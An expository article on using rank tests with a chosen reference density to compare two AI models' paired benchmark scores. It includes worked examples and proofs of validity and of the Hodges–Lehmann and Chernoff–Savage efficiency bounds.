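# Rank tests with a reference density for comparing AI models' benchmark scores

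## What does a rank test do with two models' benchmark scores?

A rank test is a statistical test that uses the order of measurements instead of their raw values. In AI evaluation, the measurements are usually two language models' scores on a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or tasks (items). Each model gets a per-item score, which may be 0 or 1 for a wrong or right answer, a mark from 1 to 5, or the fraction of a program's tests that pass. Leaderboards show the averages, and one average is nearly always higher than the other. A significance test helps to decide whether the gap is more than luck in the choice of items. Many researchers skip this step. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

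### The gap and the null hypothesis

Call the models A and B, and number the items from 1 to n. On item i the models score Aᵢ and Bᵢ, and the paired difference is Dᵢ = Aᵢ − Bᵢ. The average of these differences, D̄, is the gap on the leaderboard. D̄ is known exactly, but μ, the mean gap over all the items that the benchmark's makers might equally well have used, cannot be observed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as random draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population of questions, and μ is the mean difference in that population.

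Treating benchmark items as random draws from a wider population is an idealisation, since people write or collect them. The wider population is also sometimes irrelevant. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test with published questions, where a candidate needs to pass only those questions. But the population matters for most benchmarks, because they serve as evidence of a general ability.

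The null hypothesis is that μ = 0, so neither model is better on average. A test condenses the data into one number, the test statistic. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a level chosen in advance, commonly 5%. All p-values below are two-sided, meaning they count extreme results in favour of either model.

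A test errs if it rejects a true null hypothesis (a Type I error, or false positive) or fails to reject a false one (a Type II error). The size of a test is how often it rejects when the null hypothesis is true, and a valid test keeps its size at or below the nominal level. Power is how often the test rejects when the null hypothesis is false. A large p-value therefore doesn't prove that two models are equal. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) points out that it is only an absence of evidence against the null hypothesis, and the benchmark may have had too few items to detect a difference.

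Size and power depend on whether the differences are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) and on how heavy their tails are. The usual formulas assume i.i.d. differences, meaning that the result on one item gives no information about the result on another and that all the differences come from one distribution. Results on ten questions about the same passage of text would probably not be independent. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often than a normal distribution does, and its variance can be infinite. Krishnamachari's example is the size of computing jobs under a Pareto distribution with shape parameter 1.5. This distribution has a finite mean but infinite variance, and the sample average converges very slowly as the sample grows.

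### Paired and unpaired comparisons

An unpaired comparison treats the two models' scores as if they came from separate sets of items. A paired comparison uses the differences Dᵢ. Wang explains the advantage of pairing with school exams. Suppose A scores 50% on this year's exam and B scores 60% on last year's. B may be better, or last year's questions may have been easier. If both sat the same exam, a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap, so the same ten points are stronger evidence that B is better.

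The variance of the average gap shows where the gain comes from:

- unpaired: (Var(A) + Var(B)) / n
- paired: (Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to fail on the same items. This is common because some items are hard for almost every model. Pairing subtracts this shared difficulty. If the two models had opposite strengths, the covariance would be negative and the paired variance would be larger than the unpaired variance. The paired variance would still be the right one to use, because the unpaired formula would understate the uncertainty.

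Miller splits each score into the model's expected score on that item and a random remainder, which arises because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. The expected scores of A and B can be correlated across items, but the remainders are independent, so pairing does not reduce the noise they add. Averaging several answers per item reduces that noise.

How much does pairing save? Miller works through a case in which both models' scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Each variance is then 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24. The variance of a paired difference is 1/12, against 1/6 without pairing, so pairing halves it. (Miller gives the saving as one third, which is an arithmetical slip.) The effect on the necessary number of items is direct. To detect a true gap of 0.03 with 80% power at the 5% level, one needs approximately

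n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(D) / 0.03²

items. That is about 727 with pairing, and about 1,454 per model without it.

The reduction in real evaluations is about this large or somewhat smaller. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the variance of the paired difference is typically close to the variance of one model's scores, which is about half the variance of an unpaired difference. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the lead of a model with 50% accuracy must be about 11 percentage points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and about 8 in a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers lowers this to 2 to 4 points.

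*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a more modest result for six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference (the square root of its variance) from about 0.016 to 0.0128, but 5 of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly with or without pairing, before correction for the number of comparisons. Several of the gaps were only one or two percentage points, too small to be significant with either standard error.

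### The paired t statistic

The standard test for paired differences is the paired t-test. Its statistic divides the average difference by an estimate of that average's own standard error:

t = D̄ / (s / √n), where s = √( Σ(Dᵢ − D̄)² / (n − 1) )

Here s is the standard deviation of the n differences. If the differences are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, t follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and the p-value is the area in its two tails.

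The method goes back to Student's 1908 paper, *The Probable Error of a Mean*. Student was concerned with small samples, in which the sample standard deviation is an unreliable estimate of the population's. For a sample of ten, the normal curve gives odds of about 7,000 to 1 that the population mean is no more than 1.3 sample standard deviations above the sample mean, but the real odds are about 550 to 1. Student assumed normal data, but thought that only very extreme departures from normality would cause serious error.

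The normality assumption matters less with larger samples. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent differences is approximately normal whatever their distribution, as long as its variance is finite. In *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, Urbano (2026) therefore calls it a misconception that the t-test requires normal scores, since an approximately normal average is enough. The number of items needed depends on the shape of the distribution of differences.

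### The Wilcoxon signed-rank statistic

The best-known rank test for paired data is the signed-rank test, which Frank Wilcoxon introduced in 1945. Wilcoxon's *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods* also contains a rank test for unpaired data, which pools the two groups and ranks all the scores together. According to Urbano, the aim was to make the arithmetic easier before computers, not to make the tests robust.

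1. Compute the paired differences and drop any that equal zero.
2. Sort the remaining differences by absolute size, ignoring the sign, and give the smallest rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on.
3. Put the signs back.
4. Add up the ranks of the positive differences. The total is W⁺.

Differences of equal absolute size each get the average of the ranks they occupy. In Urbano's example, the differences −0.4, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 get the ranks 2.5, 1, 2.5 and 4, so W⁺ = 2.5 + 4 = 6.5.

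If the distribution of the differences is symmetric about zero, each rank is equally likely to carry a plus or a minus, independently of the others, so n non-zero differences have 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of signs. The two-sided p-value is the share of these patterns in which W⁺ is at least as far from its midpoint, n(n + 1)/4, as the observed value. For large n, a normal approximation with variance n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24 replaces the exact count.

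With only five items, the test can never reject at the 5% level. There are 32 possible sign patterns, so even when all five differences have the same sign, p = 2/32 = 0.0625. In Urbano's simulations with five observations, the test never rejected at that level.

### An example with eight items

Suppose models A and B both attempt eight tasks, each graded out of 100 points, and A's lead over B on each task is as follows.

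| Paired difference | −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of its absolute size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Model A did better on seven of the eight tasks and lost the other by the smallest margin of the eight. On the last task, model B might have produced something that barely ran, which would explain the 40.

The average difference is 7.56 and the standard deviation is 13.28. This gives t = 7.56 / (13.28 / √8) = 1.61. With seven degrees of freedom the p-value is about 0.15, so the t-test does not reject.

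For the signed-rank test, the positive differences have ranks 2 to 8, so their sum, W⁺, is 35 out of a possible 36. Only two of the 256 possible sign patterns give 35 or more. One has all plus signs, and the other has a minus sign only on rank 1. Two mirror-image patterns are equally extreme in B's favour, so the exact two-sided p-value is 4/256, or 0.016, and the test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

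Now let B do better on the last task, so that A leads by 7 points there instead of 40.

| | Last difference is 40 | Last difference is 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 7.56 | 3.44 |
| Standard deviation | 13.28 | 2.56 |
| t | 1.61 | 3.80 |
| p-value, t-test | 0.15 | 0.007 |
| W⁺ | 35 | 35 |
| p-value, signed-rank test | 0.016 | 0.016 |

A's average lead has shrunk by more than half, yet the t-test result has gone from not significant to clearly significant. This happens because the outlier affects both parts of the t statistic. Raising the last difference from 7 to 40 multiplies the average by 2.2 but the standard deviation by 5.2, so t falls. If that difference grew without limit, t would fall towards 1 and its p-value would rise to about 0.35. The ranks stay the same, because the last difference is the largest of the eight whether it is 7 or 40.

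*Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic, 2019) describes a permutation test that keeps the raw differences and flips their signs at random. Over all 256 sign patterns, that test also gives 4/256 here, both with the 40 and with the 7, so the use of ranks does not explain the whole result. The t-test has trouble partly because it compares a statistic from eight very uneven numbers with a curve that Student derived for normal data.

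The example also favours the rank test because the outlier points in the same direction as the other large differences. If B had instead won the last task by 40 points, the average difference would be −2.44, in favour of B, but the positive ranks would still add up to 27, well above the midpoint of 18, in favour of A. Neither test would reject (the signed-rank p-value is 0.25). Someone who wants the model with the higher average score and someone who wants the model that usually does better could reasonably choose differently from these eight results.

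Published advice on rank tests conflicts. Krishnamachari recommends them as the default for experimental data in computer science, while Urbano wants researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, to stop using the Wilcoxon test. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) uses paired t-tests and describes the Wilcoxon test as having "less power" but being "more robust". The choice sometimes makes no difference. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) ran three analyses of the range of leaderboard positions each model might hold. Replacing the t-test with the Wilcoxon test changed the ranges in only one, which compared models by their results on whole subjects.

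Urbano and colleagues propose settling such disputes by choosing the most powerful test among those that keep false positives at the nominal level. The Wilcoxon test is one candidate. Other rank tests weight the ranks differently, and for one of these the Chernoff–Savage theorem offers a large-sample guarantee relative to the t-test. For each rank test, we need to know whether it rejects no more than 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true of the population of items and, if so, whether it detects a real difference with fewer items than the t-test needs. We also need to know whether the hypothesis it rejects is μ = 0 or a different statement about how the paired differences fall around zero.

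## What is a reference density, and why does a wrong one leave the test valid?

The Wilcoxon test gives the largest of eight differences a weight of 8 and the smallest a weight of 1. An analyst could instead count every difference equally, or give the top ranks far more weight, and each choice produces a different rank test. One way to choose is to assume a distribution for the scores, called the reference density, and work out which weights would best detect a small gap if the assumption were true. The reference density determines the weights, but the test's protection against false positives comes from a separate argument that holds for any weights.

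### From a density to a set of weights

The derivation is simplest for two independent samples. Suppose model A has answered m items and model B has answered the other N − m, and the analyst pools the N scores and ranks them from 1 (lowest) to N. Let g be the reference density and G its distribution function, so that G(x) is the probability of a value no greater than x. Assume for now that B's scores come from g and A's come from g shifted upwards by a small amount θ. This is called a location shift, and it leaves the shape of the density unchanged.

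*Testing*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, starts from a formula by Hoeffding for the probability that A's scores occupy a particular set of ranks q₁, …, qₘ:

P(q) = E[ ∏ g(V(qⱼ) − θ) / g(V(qⱼ)) ] / C(N, m)

Here V(1) < … < V(N) are N draws from g in increasing order, E is the average over such draws, and C(N, m) is the number of ways to pick m ranks out of N. The weights follow in three steps.

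1. At θ = 0 every ratio in the product equals 1, so every set of ranks has the same probability, 1/C(N, m).
2. As θ rises from zero, some sets become more probable. The derivative of g(v − θ)/g(v) at θ = 0 is −g′(v)/g(v). The probability of a set therefore grows at a rate proportional to the sum, over A's ranks, of the average of −g′/g at V(qⱼ).
3. A test at the 5% level can reject for 5% of the sets. Its power rises fastest if it rejects for the sets whose probability grows fastest, which are those with the largest sums.

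The function −g′/g is the location score. At a value x, it is the rate at which the log-likelihood of x increases as the centre of the density moves upwards. The weight of rank r is the average location score of the r-th lowest of N draws from g. A simpler version replaces that draw with the matching quantile of g:

weight of rank r = (−g′/g)(G⁻¹(u)), where u = r/(N + 1)

The score function turns the relative rank u, which lies between 0 and 1, into a weight. The weights can be computed by averaging or by quantiles, and the two versions differ noticeably only in small samples. With a Gaussian reference density and three scores, the top weight is 0.85 by averaging and 0.67 by quantiles.

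If g is the true density, the test with these weights is the most powerful one in large samples against small shifts, as Hajek (1962) proved in *Asymptotically Most Powerful Rank-Order Tests*.

The test depends only on the shape of g. Shifting g leaves the weights unchanged, and stretching it multiplies them all by the same constant, which doesn't change which sets of ranks have the largest sums. This is why the same test can appear with different formulas. *A remark on the ARE between Wilcoxon's and van der Waerden's scores* (2011) gives the Wilcoxon weight as (π/√3)(2u − 1), while Wilcoxon added up the ranks.

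### Four reference densities

| Reference density | Location score at x | Weight at relative rank u | Test for two samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | x | Φ⁻¹(u) | normal-scores (van der Waerden) |
| Logistic | 2G(x) − 1 | 2u − 1 | Wilcoxon |
| Laplace | sign of x | −1 below the middle, +1 above | median test |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 4x/(3 + x²) | rises until u ≈ 0.91, then falls | no common name |

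**Gaussian.** The derivative of the standard normal density is −x times the density, so the location score is x and the weight is the normal quantile Φ⁻¹(u). The highest score gets the same weight however extreme it is. That weight grows slowly with the number of scores, from 2.33 for 99 scores to 3.09 for 999 and 3.72 for 9,999.

The **logistic** density resembles the normal but has somewhat heavier tails. It satisfies g = G(1 − G), so −g′/g = 2G − 1. The weight is therefore linear in the rank, which gives the Wilcoxon test. No weight exceeds 1, and the difference in weight between the highest and second-highest scores is the same as between any other two adjacent scores.

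The **Laplace** density, ½e^(−|x|), has a sharp peak and exponential tails. Its location score is +1 for positive values and −1 for negative ones, so the test counts how many of A's scores lie above the pooled median. An outlier above the median counts the same as a score slightly above it.

The **Student t density with 3 degrees of freedom** has much heavier tails, which shrink like 1/x⁴. The location score rises to 1.15 at x = 1.73 and then falls towards zero. A small shift of the centre changes the density far out in the tail by only a small percentage, so a value there carries little information about where the centre is. The highest of 99 scores gets a weight of 0.77 and the highest of 999 only 0.38, well below the weight of a moderately high score.

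Statisticians also use falling weights without deriving them from a density. Howard and Pimentel (2019), in *The uniform general signed rank test and its design sensitivity*, include a "redescending" score function among the four they compare, because the most extreme pairs may be outliers.

Falling weights can make a test lose power when it applies them to raw values. The Cauchy density, which has even heavier tails, has the location score 2x/(1 + x²). *Testing* shows that a test that sums this score over raw observations loses all its power as the shift grows without limit, because every term goes to zero. Ranks prevent this, because if the two samples are equally large and all of A's scores lie above all of B's, A's scores get all the positive weights and the statistic is at its maximum, however wide the gap.

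### Why the null distribution does not depend on g

We now assume only that the models don't differ, meaning that all N scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution F. F can be unknown and need not resemble g. Because F is continuous, ties have probability zero.

1. Independent draws from one distribution can trade places without changing their joint distribution. The ordering "score 1 is lowest, score 2 is next, and so on" therefore has the same probability as any other ordering.
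2. There are N! possible orderings and exactly one of them occurs, so each has probability 1/N!.
3. It follows that A's scores are equally likely to occupy any of the C(N, m) sets of m ranks.
4. The weights are N numbers that the analyst fixed in advance. Adding up the weights in each possible set gives the exact null distribution of the statistic, and the test rejects for the most extreme sets, up to 5% of them.

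F no longer matters after step 2. The reference density is used only in step 4, to generate the N numbers, and the test would be just as valid with any other numbers. For example, with four scores from each model, there are 70 possible sets of ranks for A's scores. If all of A's scores are higher than all of B's, the two-sided p-value is 2/70, or 0.029, with any of the four reference densities, whether the true distribution is normal, Pareto or some other distribution.

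A poor choice of reference density reduces the test's power but leaves the test valid. Breheny concedes in the lecture slides *Rank Tests* that assuming a density may seem a step backwards in a method meant to avoid such assumptions.

Hajek showed that a badly wrong reference density can push large-sample power below the size, so that the test rejects less often when A is slightly better than when the models are equal. This cannot happen if the weights never fall as the rank rises. According to *A remark on the ARE between Wilcoxon's and van der Waerden's scores*, large-sample power against a small shift depends on the integral of J(u) × (−f′/f)(F⁻¹(u)) over u from 0 to 1, where J is the score function, f is the true density and F is its cumulative distribution function. When the boundary terms vanish, integration by parts turns this into the integral of J′(u) × f(F⁻¹(u)), which is positive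 if J is increasing. The Gaussian and logistic weights increase with rank, so they avoid the problem. The Student t weights can cause it, but only if the true density has tall, narrow peaks in the tails, where those weights fall.

The analyst can look at the data before choosing g, as long as the labels stay hidden. Given the pooled list of scores, every assignment of the labels A and B is still equally likely under the null hypothesis. An analyst may therefore notice heavy tails in the pooled list and pick the Student t weights. Running all four tests and reporting the smallest p-value raises the false positive rate, because that choice depends on the labels. Howard and Pimentel search through a family of rank statistics for the strongest result, but they use higher critical values to account for the search.

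The t-test has a weaker guarantee, since it is only approximately valid for non-normal data and the number of items it needs depends on their distribution. In *Rank-Based Testing for Semiparametric VAR Models*, Hallin, La Vecchia and Liu (2020) stress that Gaussian methods in time-series analysis have this problem, because a method can be valid in the limit for each density without any single sample size being large enough for all of them. A rank statistic avoids the problem because, at any given sample size, it has the same null distribution for every continuous F.

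### The paired version

Benchmark comparisons are usually paired, so the two-sample proof doesn't directly apply. A's and B's scores on the same item are correlated, which means the 2n scores are not independent draws. The signed-rank version instead uses the difference between A's and B's scores on each item. It follows the same steps as the Wilcoxon test, with weights in place of the ranks.

The weights come from the same score functions. If g is symmetric about zero, a value with relative rank u among the absolute values has relative rank (1 + u)/2 in the whole distribution, so its weight is J((1 + u)/2). For the i-th smallest absolute difference, u = i/(n + 1). The Gaussian density gives the weight Φ⁻¹((1 + u)/2). The logistic density gives u, which makes the test the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and the Laplace density gives 1 for every difference, which makes it the sign test. The Student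 t weights rise until u is about 0.82 and then fall.

For the test to be valid, each sign must be plus or minus with probability ½, independently of the others, given the absolute sizes of the differences. The absolute sizes fix the weights, so the null distribution comes from the same 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of signs as in the Wilcoxon test, and neither g nor the true density affects how likely each pattern is.

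Both requirements hold if the differences are independent and each has a distribution symmetric about zero. The distributions need not be identical, so one item may produce differences of a point or two and another differences of fifty. The test also remains valid when there are ties, because tied differences can share an average weight and the argument about signs still applies. If a benchmark marks answers only as right or wrong, all non-zero differences tie, and every reference density leads to the sign test.

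The differences between two models' scores can be symmetric about zero even when the scores themselves pile up near the top of the scale, as benchmark scores often do. Symmetry follows if the two scores on each item are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the labels A and B leaves their joint distribution unchanged. For example, "A gets 0.9 and B gets 0.4" must be exactly as probable as the reverse. Then A − B has the same distribution as B − A, which is its own negative, and this is the definition of symmetry about zero.

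Suppose each model independently scores 1 with probability 0.7, ½ with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.1. These scores are heavily skewed, but the difference between them is symmetric about zero. It is +1 or −1 with probability 0.07 each, and +½ or −½ with probability 0.16 each. The difference is also symmetric when the scores are correlated, as long as they are exchangeable.

In a randomised experiment, the design provides the symmetry. Howard and Pimentel describe pairs in which chance decides who gets the treatment. If the treatment has no effect, the difference within a pair has a fixed absolute size, and its sign is plus or minus with probability ½. In a benchmark comparison, the labels A and B aren't assigned to the models at random, so exchangeability is part of the null hypothesis. It would hold if A and B were the same model under two names, but two models' scores can have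 equal averages without being exchangeable.

The sign test requires a weaker assumption because it ignores the sizes of the differences. It is exact for independent differences whenever each is as likely to be positive as negative, even if their distributions are asymmetric.

The choice of weights changes the result for the eight tasks in the earlier example, where A's score minus B's was −0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 40 points. The table gives exact two-sided p-values for those data and for a variant in which B wins the last task by 40. The second column shows how strongly each set of weights emphasises extremes on a benchmark of 99 items.

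| Reference density | Weight of the largest difference relative to the middle one (99 items) | p-value, A wins last task by 40 | p-value, B wins last task by 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3.8 | 0.016 | 0.34 |
| Logistic (Wilcoxon) | 2.0 | 0.016 | 0.25 |
| Laplace (sign test) | 1.0 | 0.070 | 0.29 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.7 | 0.016 | 0.14 |

With the original data, all four tests except the sign test reject at the 5% level. The sign test gives A's half-point loss the same weight as each win, while the other tests give that loss the smallest weight. When B wins the last task, the outlier counts against A, and no test rejects. The outlier weakens the evidence for A most under the Gaussian weights. The Student t weights limit its influence and give the smallest p-value.

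Pairing also makes the rank test depend partly on the scale of measurement. In the two-sample test, an analyst can take logarithms of all the scores, or apply any other increasing transformation, without changing a single rank. In the paired test, such a transformation can change which differences are larger. If A beats B by 0.9 to 0.8 on one item and by 0.2 to 0.15 on another, the first difference is larger on the raw scale (0.10 against 0.05), but the second is larger on the log scale (0.29 against 0.12). Taking logs therefore swaps the weights of the two differences, though both keep their signs.

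### What "valid whatever the density" covers

The term "reference density" is common in econometrics. *Semiparametrically Point-Optimal Hybrid Rank Tests for Unit Roots* (Zhou, van den Akker and Werker, 2018) uses it for a test of whether a time series drifts without returning to a fixed level. The paper describes the test as valid "irrespective of the true innovation density", where the innovations are the random shocks that drive the series. A reader could interpret such a phrase in three ways.

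- **The reference density may be wrong.** The proofs above establish this for both versions of the test, in samples of any size.
- **The true density may have any shape.** This holds for two independent samples from one continuous distribution. The paired version adds the condition that the differences are symmetric about zero.
- **The observations may depend on one another.** Neither proof allows this. The two-sample proof needs draws that can trade places, and the paired proof needs signs that are independent.

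Zhou and colleagues' guarantee applies to large samples and requires innovations that are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), with finite variance and a smooth density. Werker and Zhou (2020), in *Semiparametric Testing with Highly Persistent Predictors*, call the i.i.d. assumption "arguably restrictive" and consider it unavoidable for the innovations that ultimately drive the errors. In their simulations, the test still behaved well when the size of the shocks varied over time in ways typical of financial data, so violating the i.i.d. assumption doesn't always do harm.

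Dependence between items can greatly increase the test's false rejection rate. Suppose a benchmark of 100 items consists of five questions, each copied 20 times, and two equally good models each answer all copies of a question the same way. The sign test treats the items as 100 independent coin tosses and rejects at the 5% level when one model wins at least 61 of them. This happens whenever one model wins four or five of the five questions, which has probability 12/32. The nominal 5% test therefore rejects a true null hypothesis 37.5% of the time, and no choice of reference density would fix this.

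## What does the Chernoff–Savage theorem prove?

A rank test's reference density affects its power but not its false-positive rate. The Chernoff–Savage theorem compares the power of the normal-scores test, which uses a Gaussian reference density, with that of the t-test. Roughly, if the sample is large and one distribution is a slightly shifted copy of the other, the normal-scores test never needs more items than the t-test to detect the shift, and it needs fewer unless the data are normal.

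### Counting the items that each test needs

The relative efficiency of two tests is the ratio of the sample sizes they need to reach the same power. Breheny's *Relative efficiency* gives the example of a test that reaches 80% power with 50 observations while another needs 100. The first test's efficiency relative to the second is 100/50 = 2.

In general, this ratio depends on the size of the true gap, the level of the test and the target power. It is hard to compute exactly, but taking a limit makes the calculation manageable. Hallin, Swan and Verdebout (2013), in *On Hodges and Lehmann's "6/π Result"*, trace this idea to lecture notes that Pitman prepared for a course at Columbia University in 1948–49. If the gap stays fixed while the number of items n grows, the power of any reasonable test tends to 1, so the limiting powers don't distinguish between tests. Pitman therefore let the gap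 shrink as the sample grows, with θ = c/√n for some constant c. The standard error of an average also shrinks like 1/√n, so the gap stays the same number of standard errors wide and the power tends to a value below 1.

Suppose tests 1 and 2 need n₁ and n₂ items to detect the same small gap with the same power. The asymptotic relative efficiency (ARE) of test 1 relative to test 2 is the limit of n₂/n₁ as the gap shrinks to zero.

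For the tests compared here, the ARE depends on one number per test, the efficacy. This is the rate at which the average contribution of an item to the test statistic rises as θ moves away from zero, divided by the standard deviation of one item's contribution. At the 5% level, the power is approximately

Φ(θ√n × efficacy − 1.96)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. (This ignores the tiny chance of rejecting in favour of the wrong model.) For 80% power the bracket must equal 0.84, so the test needs

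n = (2.80 / (θ × efficacy))²

items. The ratio of two such sample sizes is the squared ratio of the efficacies. The 2.80 cancels, so neither the level nor the target power affects the result. This is a convenience of these particular tests. Deb, Bhattacharya and Sen (2021), in *Pitman Efficiency Lower Bounds for Multivariate Distribution-Free Tests Based on Optimal Transport*, also study tests whose ARE depends on both.

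The efficacy of the paired t-test is 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences, because a shift of θ raises the average difference by θ.

If the t-test needs 1,500 items to detect a small gap with 80% power, a test with an ARE of 1.5 relative to the t-test needs about 1,000. On a benchmark of fixed size where the t-test would detect the gap 80% of the time, the other test would detect it about 93% of the time.

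### The Wilcoxon test never falls below 0.864

*The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1956) showed that Wilcoxon's tests lose little power even in the worst case. When the tests appeared in 1945, statisticians generally considered them quick-and-dirty methods that would lose a lot of power, according to *Remembering Erich Lehmann* (van Zwet, 2011).

Suppose the models are equally good, and let X be a paired difference with density f and distribution function F. In a large sample, the relative rank of X is close to F(X), so a score function J gives X a weight close to J(F(X)). Adding a small θ to X raises F(X) by about θ f(X) and the weight by about θ J′(F(X)) f(X). The efficacy of the rank test is therefore the average of J′(F(X)) f(X) divided by the standard deviation of the weights.

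For the Wilcoxon test, take J(u) = u − ½. The slope J′ is 1 and the weights spread evenly over an interval of length 1, so their standard deviation is 1/√12. The average of f(X) is ∫f². Comparing the resulting efficacy, √12 ∫f², with 1/σ gives

ARE (Wilcoxon relative to t) = 12σ² (∫f²)²

To find how small this can be, we can assume that f has mean 0 and variance 1, because changing the centre or unit of measurement doesn't affect the value. We compare f with the parabolic density p(x) = a(5 − x²) for |x| ≤ √5, and zero outside, where a = 3/(20√5). This density also has mean 0 and variance 1.

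1. Because p(x) is never less than a(5 − x²), the integral ∫pf is at least a(5 − 1) = 4a.
2. Putting p in place of f gives ∫p² = 4a exactly.
3. Since ∫(f − p)² cannot be negative, ∫f² ≥ 2∫pf − ∫p² ≥ 8a − 4a = 4a.

The ARE is therefore at least 12 × (4a)² = 108/125 = 0.864. Only the parabolic density, which is zero outside a bounded interval, gives this value. With normal data, the ARE is 3/π, or about 0.955.

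In the worst case, the Wilcoxon test needs 1/0.864 = 1.157 times as many items as the t-test, or about 16% more. *A Unified and Elementary Proof of Serial and Nonserial, Univariate and Multivariate…* (Paindaveine, 2004) gives this percentage as 14.6%, and *Chernoff-Savage and Hodges-Lehmann results for Wilks' test of multivariate independence* (Hallin and Paindaveine, 2008) gives it as 13.6%. The 13.6% is 1 − 0.864, which is the difference as a share of the Wilcoxon test's sample. If the Wilcoxon test needs 1,000 items, the t-test needs 864, and the difference of 136 is 13.6% of 1,000 but 15.7% of 864.

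### The normal-scores test never falls below 1

Hodges and Lehmann conjectured that the normal-scores test would do better still, with an ARE of at least 1 relative to the t-test. Chernoff and Savage (1958), in *Asymptotic Normality and Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Test Statistics*, proved it for two independent samples, and the result extends to paired differences with a symmetric distribution. For every density f with finite variance that meets mild smoothness conditions,

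ARE (normal scores relative to t) ≥ 1

when the alternative is a location shift. Equality holds only if f is normal.

The original proof used the calculus of variations to search for the worst density. *An Elementary Method for Obtaining Lower Bounds on the Asymptotic Power of Rank Tests* (Gastwirth and Wolff, 1968) gives a much shorter proof.

Measure X in units that give it mean 0 and variance 1. Both efficacies change by the same factor, so the ARE stays the same, and the efficacy of the t-test becomes 1. Let φ be the standard normal density and define

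h(x) = Φ⁻¹(F(x))

This is the value that has the same relative rank in the normal distribution as x has in F. It is also the weight that the normal-scores test gives to x in a large sample. F(X) has a uniform distribution, so h(X) has a standard normal one, with variance 1. The efficacy of the normal-scores test is the average rate at which this weight rises, so

√ARE = E[h′(X)], where h′(x) = f(x)/φ(h(x))

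It remains to show that this average is at least 1.

**Step 1: Jensen's inequality.** The function 1/y is convex for positive y, so the average of 1/y is at least 1 divided by the average of y. With y = h′(X), this rearranges to

E[h′(X)] ≥ 1 / E[1/h′(X)]

**Step 2: integration by parts.** The density cancels in the remaining average:

E[1/h′(X)] = ∫ (φ(h(x))/f(x)) f(x) dx = ∫ φ(h(x)) dx

The derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z), and φ(h(x)) h′(x) = f(x). Integrating by parts gives

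∫ φ(h(x)) dx = ∫ x h(x) φ(h(x)) h′(x) dx = ∫ x h(x) f(x) dx = E[X h(X)]

The boundary term, x φ(h(x)), vanishes at both ends. In the upper tail it is about as large as x h(x)(1 − F(x)). This tends to zero because x²(1 − F(x)) and h(x)²(1 − F(x)) both do when X and h(X) have finite variance. The lower tail works the same way. (If f is zero over a gap inside its range, E[1/h′(X)] is smaller than E[X h(X)], and the conclusion still holds.)

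**Step 3: the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.** X and h(X) both have mean 0 and variance 1, so

E[X h(X)] ≤ √(E[X²] × E[h(X)²]) = 1

Together the steps give √ARE ≥ 1/E[X h(X)] ≥ 1, which proves the bound. If the ARE is 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality must be an equality, so h(X) is a multiple of X. Since h(X) is normal, X must be normal too. Conversely, if X is normal, then h(x) = x, so h has slope 1 everywhere and the ARE is 1.

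The proof also gives a slightly stronger bound than the theorem, an ARE of at least 1/ρ², where ρ = E[X h(X)] is the correlation between the differences and their normal scores. A normal quantile plot displays this correlation. If ρ were 0.95, for example, the normal-scores test would need at least about 10% fewer items than the t-test. The actual saving can be far larger, because the bound from Jensen's inequality may be loose. Hallin and Paindaveine stress that these theorems describe only worst cases. For some sequences of distributions, the ARE of either rank test goes to infinity.

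#### When the variance is infinite

The proof uses finite variance to standardise X, remove the boundary term and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the variance is infinite, the sample standard deviation s grows without limit as the number of items n increases. A shift of c/√n adds c/s to the t statistic, so its effect tends to zero. The t-test's power against such shifts therefore falls to its false positive rate, while the normal-scores test can still detect them, so Deb and colleagues set the ARE to infinity.

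Hallin and colleagues are more cautious. An ARE relative to the t-test exists only where the t-test is valid, and with infinite variance the t-statistic may no longer approach a normal distribution. In that case they prefer to compare two rank tests with each other, since both remain valid.

### The conditions and where the proof uses them

| Condition | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| Items are i.i.d. | A single F describes every item, and the standard error of both averages shrinks like 1/√n. |
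| The distribution has a density | F(X) is uniform, so h(X) is standard normal, and h has a slope. |
| The variance is finite | X can have variance 1, the boundary term vanishes and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is finite. |
| The alternative is a pure location shift | Every difference moves by the same θ, so the average weight rises at the rate E[h′(X)]. |
| The shift is small | Only the slope of the average weight at θ = 0 enters the ARE. |
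| The sample is large | Relative ranks are close to F(X), and the statistics are approximately normal. |
| Paired differences are symmetric about zero when the models are equal | The signed weight of x equals h(x), and a small shift leaves the ranking by absolute size unchanged on average. |

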